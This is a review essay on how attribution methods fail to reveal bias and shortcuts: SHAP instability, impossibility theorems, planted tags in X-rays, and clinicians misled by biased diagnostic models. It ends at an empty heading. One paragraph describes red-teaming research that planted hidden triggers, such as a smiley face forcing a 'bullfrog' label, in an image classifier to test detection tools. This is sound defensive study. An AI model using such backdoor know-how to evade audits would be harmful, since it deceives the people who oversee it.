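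When two features, A and B, are strongly correlated, the first tree's choice of which to split on is close to arbitrary. If it splits on A, it removes much of the signal they share. Both features are then less useful, but A keeps a slight advantage, so later trees tend to choose it again. After thousands of trees, SHAP gives A far more credit than B, although B would have predicted just as well.

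Caraker and colleagues tested this on simulated data with five equally important features correlated at 0.9. As they added trees to a single model, the credit became increasingly concentrated on one feature. This didn't happen when they averaged the SHAP values of many independently trained models. At that correlation, the agreement between rankings from repeated runs was 0.958 for the usual workflow, 0.938 for one very large model and about 0.978 for averaging. Those differences are modest, but on a real breast cancer dataset averaging raised the agreement from 0.376 to 0.925.

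A companion paper, *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The core of the proof, which the researchers checked in the proof assistant Lean, is that if features A and B are interchangeable, training can produce one model that relies more on A and another that relies more on B. A ranking that stays the same after retraining must therefore be wrong about one of the models or call A and B a tie, which makes it incomplete. The researchers also found unstable attributions in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

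They conclude that using SHAP to audit for proxy discrimination amounts to a coin flip when features are correlated. That seems too strong for race itself, which is rarely interchangeable with any single proxy, but more convincing for the proxies. A model might rely on neighbourhood after one training run and on surname after the next. An auditor suspicious only of surnames would object only to the second model, though both might treat racial groups in much the same way. Averaging over many models makes the feature ranking stable, but the result describes the whole collection rather than the one model used to decide who gets a loan.

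### SHAP rankings before and after bias mitigation

If attributions track bias, they should change when developers remove it. Anderson and Visweswaran tested this on three datasets, with models that predicted urinary infections in small children, reoffending by criminal defendants, and serious bleeding in heart patients on blood thinners. For each dataset, they trained four types of model, then retrained them with a fairness constraint.

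The constraint was equalised odds, which requires the model to have the same true and false positive rates for Black people as for everyone else. The constraint mostly worked. The larger of the gaps in these two rates fell from 0.31–0.40 to 0.03–0.07 in the models of reoffending, and from 0.29–0.54 to 0.03–0.16 in the models of infection. The bleeding models had small gaps to begin with.

The researchers then ranked the features by average SHAP importance and calculated the rank correlation between the original model and the fairer one. A correlation of 1 means that the order didn't change.

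| Type of model | Infection (7 features) | Reoffending (9 features) | Bleeding (210 features) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Random forest | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Neural network | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.91 |

Ten of the twelve correlations are above 0.8. For logistic regression, someone comparing the two rankings would struggle to tell which model had the large racial gap in its errors.

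Anderson and Visweswaran emphasise the opposite conclusion, that mitigation can significantly alter the rankings, sometimes differently for different racial groups. The neural network results give this some support. But they count a ranking as significantly different whenever they can't rule out that the old and new rankings are unrelated. With only seven features, that test has so little power that it flags a correlation of 0.93. The two large changes also came from networks that had become much worse. The infection network went from detecting about half the infections to about 1%. It met the fairness constraint by hardly ever predicting an infection in anyone, so the change in its explanations is unsurprising.

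Rankings are a crude summary, and the sizes of the scores may have changed more than their order. The results also come from only three datasets and one mitigation method. Still, they suggest that the order of a model's features is a poor guide to its fairness.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

More careful software might fix some of these problems, but two theoretical results suggest that others would remain. The first is from *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024), which examines whether a feature's score shows how the model would respond to a small change in that feature.

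The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the given input and its average output. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Marginal SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the real one. Conditional SHAP isn't linear, because in the neighbourhood example race contributes nothing to the model but still gets a score of 0.2.

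Suppose a model has only one feature, income, and its output is 0.7 for one applicant and 0.5 on average. Completeness requires income's score to be 0.2, whether the output is rising, falling or flat at this applicant's income. The score therefore doesn't show whether earning more would help the applicant. Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this to models with many features. They prove that for any score and any behaviour near the applicant, some model has both.

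The theorem assumes that the feature is continuous, or at least takes more than a few values, and that the reference data include values some distance from the applicant's. It also assumes that the type of model is flexible enough to represent the functions the proof needs, as ordinary neural networks are. Under these assumptions, an auditor who uses the attribution score to decide whether a model responds to a feature is not guaranteed to do better than a coin flip.

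This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't show that scores are useless for the models people actually train. So Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight standard datasets, with ten neural networks for each. They used SHAP and Integrated Gradients to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether small changes to it would affect the output much. Both methods were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images.

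*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls the theorem unsurprising because nobody should expect a linear summary to capture a highly nonlinear model. It argues that its own impossibility result is bleaker because that result applies to very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. But Bilodeau and colleagues also have a result for simple models, which shows that the score has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time for a family of one-variable polynomials with random coefficients.

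The theorem doesn't apply to a race column with two values, and an auditor can more easily test that column by changing the value and running the model again. For features such as income and age, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a similar test with many more evaluations. In one of their examples, with ten features and a model whose output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect a dependence more than 90% of the time with no false alarms. A developer can easily run that many, but a loan applicant can't. The test also covers only one feature at a time, so it wouldn't reveal that the neighbourhood is a proxy for race.

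The second result, from Günther and colleagues, is about what one person's explanation reveals about the rest of the model. They consider all models of a given type that make the same prediction for this applicant as the real one, and then only those that would also produce the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the second group is less flexible than the first, meaning less able to fit random labels on other data.

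Günther and colleagues prove that marginal SHAP isn't informative for decision trees of unlimited depth. An applicant's SHAP scores depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can do almost anything on other inputs without changing those scores. For trees of limited depth, SHAP is informative, because a small tree can't change its behaviour for one person without changing it for many others. They conclude that useful explanations need either a simple model or an extra guarantee, such as one that the explanation holds for everyone similar to the applicant.

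The proof assumes that inputs vary continuously, so that two people practically never share an exact value. In the Adult data, thousands of people have the same sex, race and level of education, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to the income model. Its more general lesson still seems right. One applicant's explanation is weak evidence about how a complicated model treats anyone else, and discrimination depends largely on how the model treats other people.

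### A correct answer to a narrower question

Defenders of SHAP can accept nearly all of this. Caraker and colleagues say that their theorem isn't a criticism of SHAP, which correctly computes Shapley values for each model. Chen and colleagues see no fatal flaw in having two versions, as long as people choose the one that fits their question. Günther and colleagues even give an example in SHAP's favour, a model that adds up a separate function of each feature. Marginal SHAP recovers each feature's contribution to such a model exactly. They still class the explanation as uninformative when the functions are complicated enough, because it doesn't narrow down what happens to other people. A defender could reply that it was only meant to explain this person's result.

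This is a good defence of the mathematics. The 0.010 for race is probably a fair measure of how much the race column moved the network's output, and it is useful to know that the network doesn't rely heavily on that column. The mistake is to treat the number as an answer to a broader question, such as whether the model is racially biased.

Some evidence suggests that explanations now encourage this mistake. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) studied plain-language explanations that language models wrote from SHAP results. Between 1.1% and 6.8% of them mentioned protected attributes. Excluding one dataset about students, 45 of the 46 mentions were disclaimers that the model hadn't used those attributes. Non-white applicants received more of these disclaimers, and the explanations that contained one included less about features outside the top three. In the neighbourhood example,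 such a disclaimer would be true and would probably reassure an applicant from the group with a 10% approval rate.

An auditor can avoid the mistake by reporting the gap in outcomes alongside the attributions and checking separately for proxies, which is the purpose of the lending framework in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026). A loan officer who sees only the attributions has to spot the proxy without help, and experiments with women's colleges as a proxy for gender suggest that this is hard.

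### An explanation that looks for the proxy

Another approach builds the search for proxies into the explanation. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) does this with abductive explanations. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of facts about a person that guarantees the decision, whatever the person's other features are. To find one, the algorithm starts with all the facts and removes them one at a time, putting a fact back if the decision could change without it.

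Sonna and Grastien give the example of Yahya, whom a model trained on German credit data rates as a good risk. The explanation lists his age, his savings, the length of his last loan, the purpose of the new one (a car) and his marital status (single). It doesn't mention gender, so the decision is unbiased by the usual test. But they add background knowledge, in the form of rules that all real applicants satisfy. One rule, which they learned from the dataset, is that single women never apply for car loans. Yahya's explanation can therefore apply only to men, and the method flags it as proxy discrimination.

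Sonna and Grastien prove that whenever the rules allow a proxy, one can construct two models that treat every real person identically, even though the usual test counts only one of them as biased. Their own definition considers only people who could exist, so it classifies both models the same way.

The verdict depends on how accurate the rules are. The German dataset has only 1,000 records, so many detailed combinations of features will include only men by chance, and the method could easily treat such a coincidence as a general rule. An explanation that fits only men also doesn't show that a similar woman would have received a worse rating. Finally, the method counts a feature as a proxy only if, together with some other facts, it determines the protected attribute with certainty. The neighbourhood that matches race for 90% of people would not count, although it produces a gap of 0.8 in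 approvals.

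## Searching bone-age X-rays for a shortcut nobody has named

In most cases where heatmaps exposed a shortcut, the investigators had a good idea of what to look for, but people who receive a finished model usually don't. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who has to check a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. She doesn't know that the model relies on a tag that a hospital adds to its images. They ask whether explanations of the model's outputs would let her find out.

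It is hard to tell whether an explanation of an ordinary model is correct, because nobody knows exactly which shortcuts the model has learned. Adebayo and colleagues therefore planted shortcuts in the training data, confirmed that the resulting models used them, and compared the explanations with what a correct explanation would show.

### Planting a tag, a stripe or a blur

In their main example, models sort X-rays of children's hands into five bone-age stages, from infancy to after puberty, which is a routine task for radiologists. The researchers altered the training images of one stage, pre-puberty. They pasted on a hospital tag reading "MGH" in one version, added a pair of vertical stripes in another, and blurred the background in a third. They also planted these signals in knee X-rays and in photographs of ten dog breeds.

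A model trained on such images won't necessarily use the planted signal, so the researchers defined a spurious score. They take images that have no tag and that the model doesn't classify as pre-puberty, add the tag, and count how often the answer changes to pre-puberty:

spurious score = P( output is "pre-puberty" with the tag | output was something else without it )

They call a model "spurious" if it scores above 0.85 for one of the signals, and "normal" if it scores below 0.1 for all three signals and every class. In a spurious model, that signal alone changes the answer for more than 85% of these images.

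The score detects the shortcut without any explanation, but someone has to know which signal to paste in, and the engineer doesn't know.

### How similar the heatmaps looked

The researchers tested four attribution methods: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network. They compared pairs of heatmaps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which works patch by patch and gives 1 for identical images. As a rule of thumb, they treated 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

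They made three kinds of comparison:

- **Known signal:** the spurious model's heatmap of a tagged image, against a correct one that highlights only the tag. A high value is good.
- **Clean image:** the spurious model's heatmap of an image without the tag, against the normal model's heatmap of the same image. A high value is bad, because the engineer would see nothing unusual.
- **False alarm:** the two models' heatmaps of the same tagged image. A high value is bad, because the normal model appears to rely on the tag too. A variant compares the normal model's heatmap with the one that highlights only the tag.

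These are the results for bone age:

| Signal and comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, clean image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag, false alarm (variant) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Stripe, known signal | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
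| Blur, known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, clean image | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

All four methods highlighted the tag and the stripe when the image contained them, but they also highlighted the tag for models that didn't use it. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient's heatmaps came closer to highlighting only the tag for the normal model (0.76) than for the model that relied on the tag (0.71).

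The heatmaps did not reveal the blur even to someone who knew about it, but this result is less certain than the one for the tag. The stripe figures come from an appendix, and the matching appendix table for blur gives much higher values, from 0.49 to 0.92.

The clean-image figures are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods don't reveal an unknown tag or stripe. Guided Backprop fits this conclusion, since its heatmaps for the two models were very similar. The other three methods scored 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak similarity by the paper's own rule of thumb, so their heatmaps did differ. To tell whether the tag caused the difference, an engineer would need to know how similar the heatmaps of two normal models are. If that figure is also about 0.37, the difference isn't evidence of a tag.

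### Why a clean image doesn't show the tag

An attribution can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise anyone checking for a visible shortcut to use images that contain it and to explain the output for the class associated with it. This advice only helps someone who already suspects the tag.

A model might treat the absence of a tag as evidence against pre-puberty, but attribution methods are badly suited to showing this. Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's accumulated gradient by the difference between the pixel's value and a reference value, which the researchers set to black. If the corner is black, the difference and the score are both zero, however much the model relies on the tag. A plain gradient can be non-zero there, so a heatmap could highlight the empty corner, but the gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in brightness,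 which is not much like adding a tag.

How much this matters depends on where the auditor's images come from. Developers who test on data from the same source as the training data will have images with tags, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the horse photographs, but a hospital that buys the model and tests it on its own X-rays may have none.

### The blinded study

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study in which 200 people judged models that identify dog breeds. The researchers randomly chose which participants to tell about possible shortcuts. The study compared SmoothGrad heatmaps with two other kinds of explanation and with a control condition that showed only the model's predictions.

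One of the alternatives was TCAV, which measures how strongly a class's score responds to a concept the user defines with example images, such as images with hospital tags. The other used influence functions, which rank the training images by how much each affected the model's error on a given image. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

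| Explanation | Not told, normal model | Not told, spurious model | Told, normal model | Told, spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None (control) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the group using TCAV clearly rejected the spurious models, and only when warned. A median rating of 3 is not reassuring for a model that a stray tag can fool, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective when the shortcut is unknown.

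Still, the results are a little better than that conclusion suggests. Without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV explanations rated the spurious models a point below the normal ones, while the control group rated both at 4. Influence functions seem to have made people more wary of every model. The median ratings are also erratic. In the control condition, people who knew about possible shortcuts rated the spurious models higher than the normal ones, which is hard to explain except as noise.

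Only 51 of the 200 participants described themselves as machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. The study is also weak evidence about clinicians reading X-rays, who would know that a hospital tag has nothing to do with bone age.

### The sanity checks of 2018

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues had already warned in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that a heatmap can't explain what a model has learned if it looks the same once the learning is gone. They proposed two tests. One replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and checks whether the heatmap changes. The other trains a new network on shuffled labels until it has memorised them, then compares its heatmaps with those of one trained on the correct labels.

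Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backprop failed because its heatmaps hardly changed when the weights were random. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. Randomising the top layers scrambled the signs of its scores almost immediately, but the outline of the bird in the test photograph remained visible. The heatmaps that failed looked very much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that finds sharp boundaries in an image without using a model.

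This fits the bone-age results. Guided Backprop had the highest similarity in almost every comparison, whether high similarity was good or bad, as one would expect if its heatmaps depend mostly on the image.

Critics have since argued that the tests are less decisive than they seem. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that when a picture contains only a handwritten digit on a blank background, any sensible heatmap will highlight the digit, whether or not the network has been trained. They instead built tasks with two objects, such as an espresso next to a baboon, where only one determines the label. Guided Backprop passed in their examples because it highlighted both objects for an untrained network but only the relevant one for a trained network.

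Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raise two further objections to the randomisation test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. First, randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact, so any part of an image that the lower layers ignore stays irrelevant, and a faithful heatmap should keep some of its structure. Second, noisy heatmaps do well on the test. SSIM is close to zero for two unrelated patches of static, so a method whose heatmaps are mostly static will appear very sensitive to the model. When they instead blurred parts of the image and measured the effect on the output, Guided Backprop did better than plain gradients.

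The objection about noise also applies to the bone-age study. Gradient heatmaps are noisy, so their low similarity on clean images may have nothing to do with the planted tag.

A heatmap that really is the same for every model still can't explain any of them. But passing the checks shows little, and a method can fail them for more than one reason. Yona and Greenfeld suggest asking which method works best for a particular task, using tasks where the right answer is known. Planted shortcuts roughly provide such tasks.

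### A classifier that reads the heatmaps

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied more directly to the 2022 study in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, arguing that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. They first showed that the study's measures can be uninformative. Heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal comparison, against 1.000 for ideal heatmaps.

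Noise scored high here, although Binder and colleagues proved that it can score close to zero. The difference is probably due to scaling. The SSIM formula includes constants, and if the values in two heatmaps vary little compared with those constants, the heatmaps score as nearly identical. Whatever the reason, a similarity of 0.4 or 0.9 means little without a baseline.

Cardozo and colleagues replaced the similarity measures with a classifier that does the engineer's job:

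1. For each planted signal, train 100 models that rely on it and 100 that don't.
2. Compute explanations from 70 models of each kind, and train a classifier to tell which kind an explanation came from.
3. Test the classifier on explanations from the remaining 60 models. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The experiments used two datasets of simple geometric shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes, and three signals: a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole image. For Integrated Gradients, the scores on dSprites were 0.80 for the square, 0.83 for the stripe and 0.72 for the noise. On 3dshapes, all three scores were between 0.99 and 1.

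The most surprising results are for clean images from classes in which the researchers had planted nothing. The classifier was still right 59–69% of the time on dSprites and at least 98% on 3dshapes, even though these images contain no square for the heatmaps to highlight. Learning a shortcut apparently also changes how the model handles other images, which leaves traces in the heatmaps. Cardozo and colleagues see nothing in these heatmaps that a person could use.

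The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because Adebayo and colleagues asked whether people would notice the shortcut, while Cardozo and colleagues asked whether the information needed to detect it is in the explanations. The classifier had a large advantage, since it had learned from 140 models, half of which relied on the shortcut it was looking for. The engineer has only one model, and to copy this method she would have to train dozens of models with a shortcut she can't name. Even from a perfect score, she would learn only that something is wrong with her model, not that the tag is the cause.

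### False alarms in newer tests

By 2026 the false-alarm problem looked worse than in 2022. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs in three settings. In the first, they put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, which made it a useful shortcut. In the second, they put it on half of each, so it carried no information. In the third, they left it out.

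The networks in the first setting learned the shortcut. Their AUROC, the probability of ranking a random dog above a random cat, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on photographs where the watermark was uninformative. The researchers applied five attribution methods, including versions of SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation, to the same test photographs with and without the watermark. They divided the average importance of the pixels in the watermark's area by the average for the whole image.

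This ratio was about 2 with the watermark and about 1 without it for networks from every setting. The watermark's presence explained 45–67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether a network had learned the watermark as a shortcut or had been trained with it equally often on cats and dogs explained only 2–3%. The watermark received the most importance in networks trained without any watermarks.

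Storing the images so that high numbers meant dark pixels instead of bright ones produced an even stranger result. The pictures were the same and the networks were about as accurate, but three of the five methods now gave the watermark's area less importance when the watermark was there. For one of them, Integrated Gradients, this happened only with networks trained on watermarked images.

Clark and colleagues suggest that heatmaps may have highlighted earlier shortcuts, including the source tag on the horse photographs, more because they were conspicuous than because the model used them. That seems a fair criticism of the heatmap as evidence, but the model did use the tag, because its confidence fell when Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out. The new study is also limited, since it used only one type of network and ignored the signs of the scores, which were what changed most for Integrated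 Gradients in the 2018 checks.

### Comparing models and pooling explanations

One way to avoid false alarms is to compare the suspect model with others. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) compares it with a similar model trained on balanced data and with one trained to predict a sensitive attribute such as sex. The method ranks image regions by their importance to each model across a whole dataset, then tests whether the suspect model's ranking resembles the sex predictor's. This can work on chest X-rays and brain scans, where people can't see the signs of sex, but someone must first choose sex as the attribute to test.

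Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, look at the network's internal values instead of the image's pixels. They planted a microscope artefact in skin-cancer images and found that common concept-based methods, including a version of TCAV's approach, flagged it even in a model trained without it. The methods did so because the artefact was correlated with melanoma in the images used for the audit. The team's method divides the variation in each layer among all the named concepts and the diagnosis, and assigns shared variation to the strongest contributor. It attributed less than 1% of the variation to the artefact in the last two layers of the model trained without it, and up to 43% at the output of models that had learned it.

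The method also reports how much variation the named concepts leave unexplained. A large remainder could mean that the auditor has missed a shortcut, or that the network represents the named concepts in a way that a linear method can't capture.

Pooling explanations comes closer to finding a shortcut that nobody has named. *RoentMod* (2025) notes that experts otherwise have to review large sets of saliency maps by hand. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) largely automate this kind of review for sound. They trained classifiers on recordings in which, for example, applause always came with laughter. From each recording, they kept only the moments that mattered most to the classifier's output. Six AI models then described these moments, and a language model collected the descriptions that recurred.

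Four of the five classifiers had learned their shortcut. The method named three of these shortcuts (laughter, male speech and "speaking") and described the fourth, wind, as a "continuous sound". In the fifth case, dogs barking near clocks, the classifier hadn't learned the shortcut and the method didn't report a clock. That is encouraging about false alarms, but only one case. The method also didn't report the extra sounds for classifiers trained without them, though the recordings used for those classifiers probably didn't contain the sounds.

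This method could find laughter without being told to look for it, but only if the recordings contained laughter. Recent image tests have the same requirement. In *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025), pooled heatmaps revealed a watermark once it was on about 15% of the training images, but the test images had the watermark too. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) plants a coloured patch on pictures of dogs, then looks for it by adding the same patch to pictures of ships.

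An engineer with only clean X-rays might do better with tools that generate images from scratch to provoke a particular output. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 triggers in an image classifier, such as a smiley face that made it label images "bullfrog". They gave 16 attribution methods images that contained a trigger, and most struggled to beat an edge detector at marking it. The tools that generate images were more useful for finding the triggers, even without such examples, though Casper and colleagues still see much room for improvement.

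## Clinicians shown heatmaps from a biased diagnostic model

A heatmap that correctly shows a model relying on the wrong part of an X-ray helps the patient only if a clinician notices and disregards the prediction. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether clinicians do this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, December 2023). They showed 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states predictions from diagnostic models, some of them deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps. The biased predictions made the clinicians' diagnoses much less accurate, and the heatmaps barely helped, even though they highlighted areas that had nothing to do with the disease.

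The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

### A model that predicted pneumonia for every patient aged 80 or over

In acute respiratory failure, the lungs can't get enough oxygen into the blood or enough carbon dioxide out of it. Common causes include pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), which need different treatments and can be hard to tell apart. The participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat such patients. In an online survey, each read nine vignettes (short case descriptions) that gave a patient's symptoms, physical examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. They judged each of the three diagnoses separately,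 since a patient can have more than one.

The first two vignettes had no AI predictions and measured the clinicians' baseline accuracy. The next six came with predictions, three from a standard model and three from a biased one. The last came with advice from an imaginary colleague. The trial's registration, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, describes three versions of the bias:

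- **Pneumonia:** the model always gave a high likelihood if the patient was 80 or older.
- **Heart failure:** it always gave a high likelihood if the patient's body mass index was 30 or more.
- **COPD:** it always gave a high likelihood if the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray.

Each clinician encountered only one of these biases and saw standard predictions for the other two diagnoses. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with all the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

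The University of Michigan published an example of each kind of heatmap. For a patient with pneumonia, the standard model's heatmap highlights part of a lung. For a patient without pneumonia, the biased model's heatmap highlights bones outside the lungs. The researchers had trained this model to predict age, and bones tend to lose density as people get older. Some clinicians still diagnosed the second patient with pneumonia.

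### Accuracy with and without heatmaps

Clinicians' baseline accuracy was 73%. The Hospitalist reports the change from baseline in each condition, and the last column of the table adds that change to 73%.

| Model | Heatmaps | Change (percentage points) | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | – | 73% |
| Standard | No | +2.9 | about 76% |
| Standard | Yes | +4.4 | about 77% |
| Biased | No | −11.3 | about 62% |
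| Biased | Yes | −9.1 | about 64% |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by roughly four times as much as the standard model raised it. A random yes-or-no guess is right half the time, so the biased predictions eliminated about half of the clinicians' advantage over guessing.

Heatmaps reduced the harm from the biased model by 2.3 percentage points after rounding, which Healthcare Dive notes was not statistically significant. The study could have missed a modest benefit. But even if the 2.3 points are real, they make up only a fifth of the loss, and clinicians with heatmaps still did much worse than they had with no AI. Heatmaps also appeared to add 1.5 points with the standard model. If they mainly helped clinicians catch bad predictions, one would expect them to help much more with the biased model than with the standard one.

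Most of the fall was in specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians correctly judge not to have it. This fits the study's design, because all three biases made the model predict a disease too often. Adding heatmaps did little to restore specificity.

### Why highlighted bones were not enough of a warning

These heatmaps showed the model's problem much more clearly than the attributions in most of the earlier cases where an explanation failed. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team considered the heatmaps obvious because they focused entirely on areas unrelated to the condition. The team had expected clinicians to notice and stop relying on the predictions. Clinicians in the heatmap group also saw three vignettes with the standard model, so they had normal heatmaps to compare with the strange ones.

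The accuracy figures can't show exactly what went wrong. Some clinicians may have overlooked the highlighted bones, while others may have noticed them and decided the model was probably right anyway. A prediction can sway people by itself, as biased advice did in an experiment on emergency calls.

One possible reason is that the clinicians weren't familiar with AI. Jabbour points out that they have to understand an explanation before they can use it to find a fault. A clinician who has rarely seen a heatmap might assume that highlighted bones are a quirk of the software. The researchers studied clinicians who make treatment decisions, and acknowledge that other clinicians might understand the heatmaps better.

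Even radiologists don't seem to do much better. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps with numerical details reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions. The researchers had designed these explanations by hand, so the result is better evidence of how radiologists use heatmaps than of how any attribution method performs.

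Another possible reason is that a heatmap shows where a model's evidence is, but not what the evidence means. To identify the pneumonia model's bias, a clinician would have to infer from highlighted bones that the model was using bone density, and then connect bone density to age. The COPD bias is even harder to identify, because a filter can change the whole image. This is a good explanation of why clinicians might not have identified the bias, but a weaker one of why they followed the prediction. To doubt the prediction, they only had to notice that a diagnosis of pneumonia didn't seem to depend on the lungs.

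Clinicians may also have interpreted the heatmaps to fit the diagnosis. The biased predictions were often medically plausible, because old age raises the risk of pneumonia and obesity raises the risk of heart failure. A clinician who already finds pneumonia likely in an 82-year-old can look for signs of it in the lungs and ignore the highlights elsewhere. A heatmap that does highlight the lungs helps even less, because both pneumonia and heart failure can cause changes there. The study didn't test this explanation directly, but research with neurosurgeons gives it some support.

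### Neurosurgeons grading brain tumours

Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, studied a model that made ordinary mistakes instead of planted ones. They asked 35 neurosurgeons in Canada, 21 of them still in training, to read 25 brain MRI scans and decide whether each glioma, a common type of brain tumour, was a glioblastoma (grade IV) or a less aggressive grade II or III tumour. The surgeons first gave their own answer, then could change it after seeing the model's prediction and again after seeing a SmoothGrad heatmap.

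The surgeons' average accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with the heatmap added. The first increase was statistically significant (p = 0.002) and the second was not (p = 0.35). The model alone was 88.0% accurate, about the same as the surgeons with its help.

These averages combine cases where the model was right with cases where it was wrong. Jin and colleagues report the surgeons' changes of mind in enough detail to separate the two. The table shows how many of the surgeons' 759 readings were wrong at each step.

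| Step | Errors when the model was right (670 readings) | Errors when the model was wrong (89 readings) |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon alone | 94 (14%) | 39 (44%) |
| With prediction | 58 (9%) | 47 (53%) |
| With heatmap | 54 (8%) | 46 (52%) |

After seeing the model's prediction, surgeons corrected 36 errors and made eight new ones. Every answer they changed at this step moved towards the model's. The heatmap should have helped them with the eight new errors, but their total errors on cases the model got wrong fell by only one. Surgeons changed 13 answers after seeing the heatmap, nine correctly and four incorrectly.

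The percentages in the right-hand column come from only three scans, so they could easily have been different with other patients. No comparison group looked at the scans again without a heatmap, so some of the 13 changes might have happened anyway.

Unfaithfulness is a less likely explanation for the heatmaps' failure because the researchers had compared 16 attribution methods and chosen SmoothGrad as the most faithful to this model. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) also found that SmoothGrad reliably located known features in brain scans, unlike Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation. Unfaithfulness is still possible, since SmoothGrad gave false alarms in the bone-age tests.

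Jin and colleagues instead blame the lack of reasons, context and descriptions of clinical features. A surgeon can't tell from a bright patch on a tumour which of its properties led the model to call it a glioblastoma. A right and a wrong diagnosis would both concern the same tumour, so a heatmap that highlights it is compatible with either.

The surgeons also disagreed considerably about what the heatmaps showed. They rated how closely each one matched their clinical judgement, from 0 to 10. The average was 6.1, but the standard deviation for each heatmap was between 2.4 and 3.0. One heatmap for a correct prediction averaged only 3.1. Another averaged 6.7 for a prediction recorded as wrong, though the researchers question the recorded diagnosis in that case.

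Unfamiliarity with AI could also have played a part, since half of the 28 surgeons who answered a question about AI had at most heard of it. About two-thirds of the surgeons wanted an explanation for fewer than 30% of the scans, and they were more likely to want one when they disagreed with the model. That is a sensible way to save time, but it works badly for bias that looks reasonable, because a doctor who agrees with a biased prediction has little reason to check how the model reached it. Asked why they would consult a heatmap, 18 surgeons chose building and calibrating trust, and only five chose checking for fairness and bias.

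### Where physicians looked when the advice was dangerous

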